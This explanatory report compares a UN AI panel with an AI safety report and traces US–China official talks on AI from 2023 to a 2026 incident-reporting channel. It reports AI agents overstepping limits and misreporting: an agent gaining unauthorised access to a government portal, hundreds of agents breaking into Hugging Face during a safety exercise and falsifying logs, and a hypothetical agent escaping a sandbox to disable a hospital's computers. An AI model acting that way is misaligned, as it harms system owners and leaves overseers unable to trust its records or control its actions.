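A yearly report is arguably too slow for AI. The UN panel's figures ended in May 2026, and Ressa said in July that this already felt like a while ago. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It has worked very fast by the IPCC's standards. It first met in March, and Ressa said its members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

Working quickly led to errors in the United Nations panel's report. It supports a claim that AI tools have helped pupils by citing a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers and had nothing to do with today's AI. The sentence that defines the panel's consensus says that members' agreement is broad "but not unilateral", where it presumably means "unanimous". These errors do not discredit the main findings, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them. The safety report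 went through several stages of outside review and took much longer. A short, properly reviewed brief on one subject would be a better way to save time than a hurried report on everything.

The UN panel and the safety report are unbalanced in different ways. The panel's members come from 37 countries, and almost half are women. Only two come from the United States and two from China, although those countries develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The safety report's writers are closer to the research on advanced AI, but almost all of those with a listed institution work in North America or Europe, and several work for organisations in the AI safety community. A government in Africa might well trust the panel more on languages and access, and the safety report more on whether a model can deceive its testers.

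Funding is another possible source of imbalance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation, paid for much of the UN panel's work. Fudan University notes that rich countries and a few foundations still fund most bodies meant to serve poorer countries. The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and nothing in the report obviously favours the donors. Still, a panel that depends on voluntary contributions may hesitate to offend its few donors.

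The charge of false consensus is more serious. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", but according to the report, no member has to endorse every point. If every member did have to agree, one sceptic could keep out an alarming claim, and the report may understate the dangers. Otherwise, some findings may have less support than readers assume. The charge is weaker against the safety report, because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped to write or advise on it. Their participation shows that sceptics could object to the text, though not that they agreed with it.

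The experts describe futures in which AI stalls as well as futures in which it escapes control, so Bengio would answer that they do not hide their uncertainty. But a minister cannot tell from these descriptions how likely each future is, or how many panel members take the worst of them seriously. The panel could ask its 40 members to estimate the likelihoods and publish the range without names. The answers would differ widely, and a minister deciding how much to spend on precautions would learn more from the spread than from a sentence that all 40 could accept.

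## Official talks between the United States and China on AI, 2023–2026

The scientists who assess AI for the United Nations leave policy to governments. The American and Chinese governments matter most because companies in their countries develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency hotline for AI. The presidents agreed to begin talks on AI risks, and their officials met in Geneva six months later.

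### Two accounts of Geneva

The United States and China held their only official round of talks on AI of the Biden years on 14 May 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's website, describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange on AI's risks, governance and economic uses. According to Zhang (2024), both sides acknowledged that AI brings opportunities as well as risks.

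Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a less friendly account. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the fear that AI might escape human control as an academic question. The Chinese officials soon turned to American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose to limit a capability.

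The two accounts are compatible, since a diplomat can call a meeting constructive even if his side changed the subject. The suspicion was also reasonable, because the United States was already withholding chips from China and a limit on the most powerful models might have preserved the American lead. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946.

A second explanation, from Sullivan, is that Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about building a machine that matches people at every mental task, so they saw loss of control as a problem for others. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. If he is right, China's indifference in Geneva may have been partly a bargaining position.

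Some Chinese experts had suggested an easier agenda. In an article on what the AI dialogue could cover, researchers at Tsinghua University saw some agreement on basic principles for military AI but expected more from talks on subjects such as crime, terrorism and AI's effects on society. Officials could have discussed these without discussing either country's most advanced models, but they would also have avoided the danger that worried the Americans most.

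### What the presidents agreed in Peru

The two governments later agreed to hold a second round of talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). The main result of this period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be much stricter than the actual promise. Command and control includes the radars and satellites that detect an attack, the networks that carry orders and the software that helps officers plan a response. A country could use AI in all of these and still keep the promise, as long as a person made the final decision. If a program wrongly reported that 200 missiles would land in 15 minutes, the president would still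 decide how to respond, but most of what he knew would come from that program.

Neither country can check that the other keeps the promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program would order a launch, which depends on procedures and code that both countries keep among their closest secrets. Even an inspector who saw the code could confirm only what it did that day, since engineers could replace it later. The leaders also gave up little by making the promise, because a leader has little reason to want a machine to make this decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI.

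He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem particularly interested.

### Mythos, runaway agents and the agreement of September 2026

American interest returned in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed completely within a few weeks.

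On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported two months later that the governments had released few details. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that the United States needed the talks to see where China was going with AI. Without them, she said, it could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little in the talks.

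According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. VOA reported a separate case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The heads of several AI companies called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to help the United States.

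Economic officials prepared the agreement. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on trade, mentions AI only in its last sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. According to the news site Arab48, Bessent named AI agents that nobody controls and cyberattacks by non-state groups as two such risks before the summit.

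Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the result. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
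| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using its own term. The difference probably matters little as long as both names mean the same technology. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for machines far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could say that the model involved was not superintelligent.

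More seriously, the White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require its use. Xinhua also reported that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If they do, officers may have a second way to ask about an AI incident that looks like an attack.

### How an incident channel could work

If an AI agent built on an American model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Chinese investigators who traced the attack to the United States would have to decide whether the American government had ordered it. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A message from Washington might prevent this, but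 only if it knows about the accident.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Even the 24 hours that California's law allows for the most urgent reports could be too long when a foreign government is already deciding how to respond. A company may also learn of an incident late, especially if its AI agents falsify their logs.

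The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notice. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as the failure of a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give warning before much damage had occurred, but it might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would produce few notices, but some would arrive after the victim had begun to retaliate. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

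The people who answer the messages would need technical training. An official who receives a report that an agent has "left its sandbox" must know that this means it has escaped an isolated test environment, and judge whether it could reach a power station. Triolo thinks the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would also need a common vocabulary. The Chinese expert Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. These levels could match each kind of incident to a specific action. For example, at the lowest level, technical staff might exchange a written notice within a few days. At a middle level, they might speak within hours and confirm that the developer had shut the agent down, and at the highest, they would alert the leaders immediately, at any hour.

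A scale like this would spare officials from negotiating the meaning of "serious" during a crisis. But it would work badly if either side chose the level for political reasons. A government could overrate a minor break-in to embarrass its rival, or underrate a major one to avoid embarrassment itself. Basing the levels on agreed measurements, such as the number of computers affected or whether a hospital or power station had stopped working, would make this harder.

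Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice may reveal what the sender's models can do. If it also describes the weakness an agent used, the recipient could exploit it against someone else. A first message could leave most of this out and state only when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it is continuing and what the sender is doing to stop it.

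Protecting secrets makes it harder to convince the recipient, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. A government telling the truth could make its claim more believable by shutting down the agent at once and handing over records that the Chinese investigators could compare with their own. It would probably hesitate to share such records for the first time in an emergency, so the two sides would gain from practising with minor incidents.

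### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent described a somewhat larger programme for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two governments would exchange the best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

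Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese officials objected, and the dispute overshadowed the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government's summary also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global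 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the new AI dialogue that month.

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview after he returned. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of it. In the first, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second is much weaker because it would let a general order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, which the first would rule out.

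Xi's published remarks concern human control of AI in general, so they do not show which version he accepted. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would be even harder to verify than the promise in Peru because it covers far more weapons and decisions.

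### Did private experts influence the talks?

Experts had been discussing these subjects in private for years before officials did. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks agreed to set up a working group to simulate military uses of AI and design procedures for crises and emergencies. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes this as future work, so it does not show that the participants had designed a channel before officials wanted one.

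Xi apparently favoured an emergency channel at Woodside in 2023, before most proposals were published. In May 2024, two weeks after the Geneva meeting, *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) called for the two governments to hold regular talks on AI. That October, an article in China Daily (2024) recommended creating departments to detect AI accidents and a way for the governments to communicate about risks. Private experts may have suggested the emergency channel to Xi's officials before Woodside, but the idea could also easily have come from the nuclear hotline of 1963.

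Access is easier to show. Fu Ying, who took part in the talks with Brookings, had been a vice foreign minister and could reach people in government. On the American side, Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track 2 dialogue with China. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024) records that participants discussed AI and drew up recommendations in Suzhou in December 2023. In October 2025 they agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone, according to the committee (2026). However, Bessent spoke more than six weeks after the September agreement, and a speech to an organisation is weak evidence that its experts advised him.

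Sullivan, a government official, is the best-documented messenger. He told the incoming administration to continue the dialogue but failed to interest it. No comparable account names a private expert who brought the idea of the incident channel to Bessent or He Lifeng and changed their minds.

The agreements also contain little that points to a particular group of experts. An emergency line and a promise of human control are obvious ideas that many people had recommended. The more unusual proposals, such as national departments to detect AI accidents or Liu Chong's levels of response, were not in what the two governments announced in September.

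The timing suggests that the models and accidents of 2026 did more than expert advice to change the Trump administration's position. Experts had offered similar advice throughout 2024 and 2025, while the administration showed little interest. It changed course within weeks of Mythos, and by September Bessent was worrying about runaway agents and cyberattacks, much like those that had just occurred. Private dialogues may still have helped on the Chinese side. Chinese officials had called loss of control theoretical in 2024 but were now negotiating a channel for it. Scientists from both countries had met them in the meantime, but the officials had also seen Mythos.

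Politicians could not judge from a model's release alone how dangerous it was, and people at Anthropic were among the experts who raised the alarm over Mythos. Amodei then argued publicly that stricter regulation would require cooperation with China. Specialists inside the companies probably did more to put AI on the agenda in 2026 than the participants in private dialogues. But these company specialists had a commercial interest in the rules that might follow, and they did more to warn of the danger than to design the diplomatic response.

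The two governments would probably have set up some kind of channel without the private dialogues, since a frightened leader who knows about the nuclear hotline will think of one. But starting might have been harder. After years of meetings, the two countries had experts who knew one another and a glossary of AI terms that officials could use. It is unknown how much officials have relied on the experts or the glossary.

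### The case for expecting little more

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. In remarks reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither therefore has much reason to accept a limit.

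Other sceptics think the United States would lose by negotiating. Remler warned the Trump administration to keep its national interests in view, and the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China presents itself as the weaker party and so wins larger concessions. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they regarded AI as a race that one country would win outright. Four months later the administration agreed to a dialogue, but neither government promised to slow down or to let the other inspect anything.

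The sceptics' argument is strongest against limits on building powerful models, because a country that kept to a limit while its rival cheated could fall permanently behind, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect cheating. The argument is much weaker against a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States can warn China about a runaway AI agent without giving up its lead, and McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

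Some supporters of the talks also have modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first aim is for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Tsinghua CISS is more hopeful and finds that the heads of leading AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about the dangers of advanced AI. That may give officials better-informed people to consult, but the laboratories are competing with one another.

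The dispute over chips, which helped spoil the Geneva talks, could still interrupt the current ones. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new American restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce ends badly, the Treasury officials who negotiated the incident channel will be busy with tariffs.
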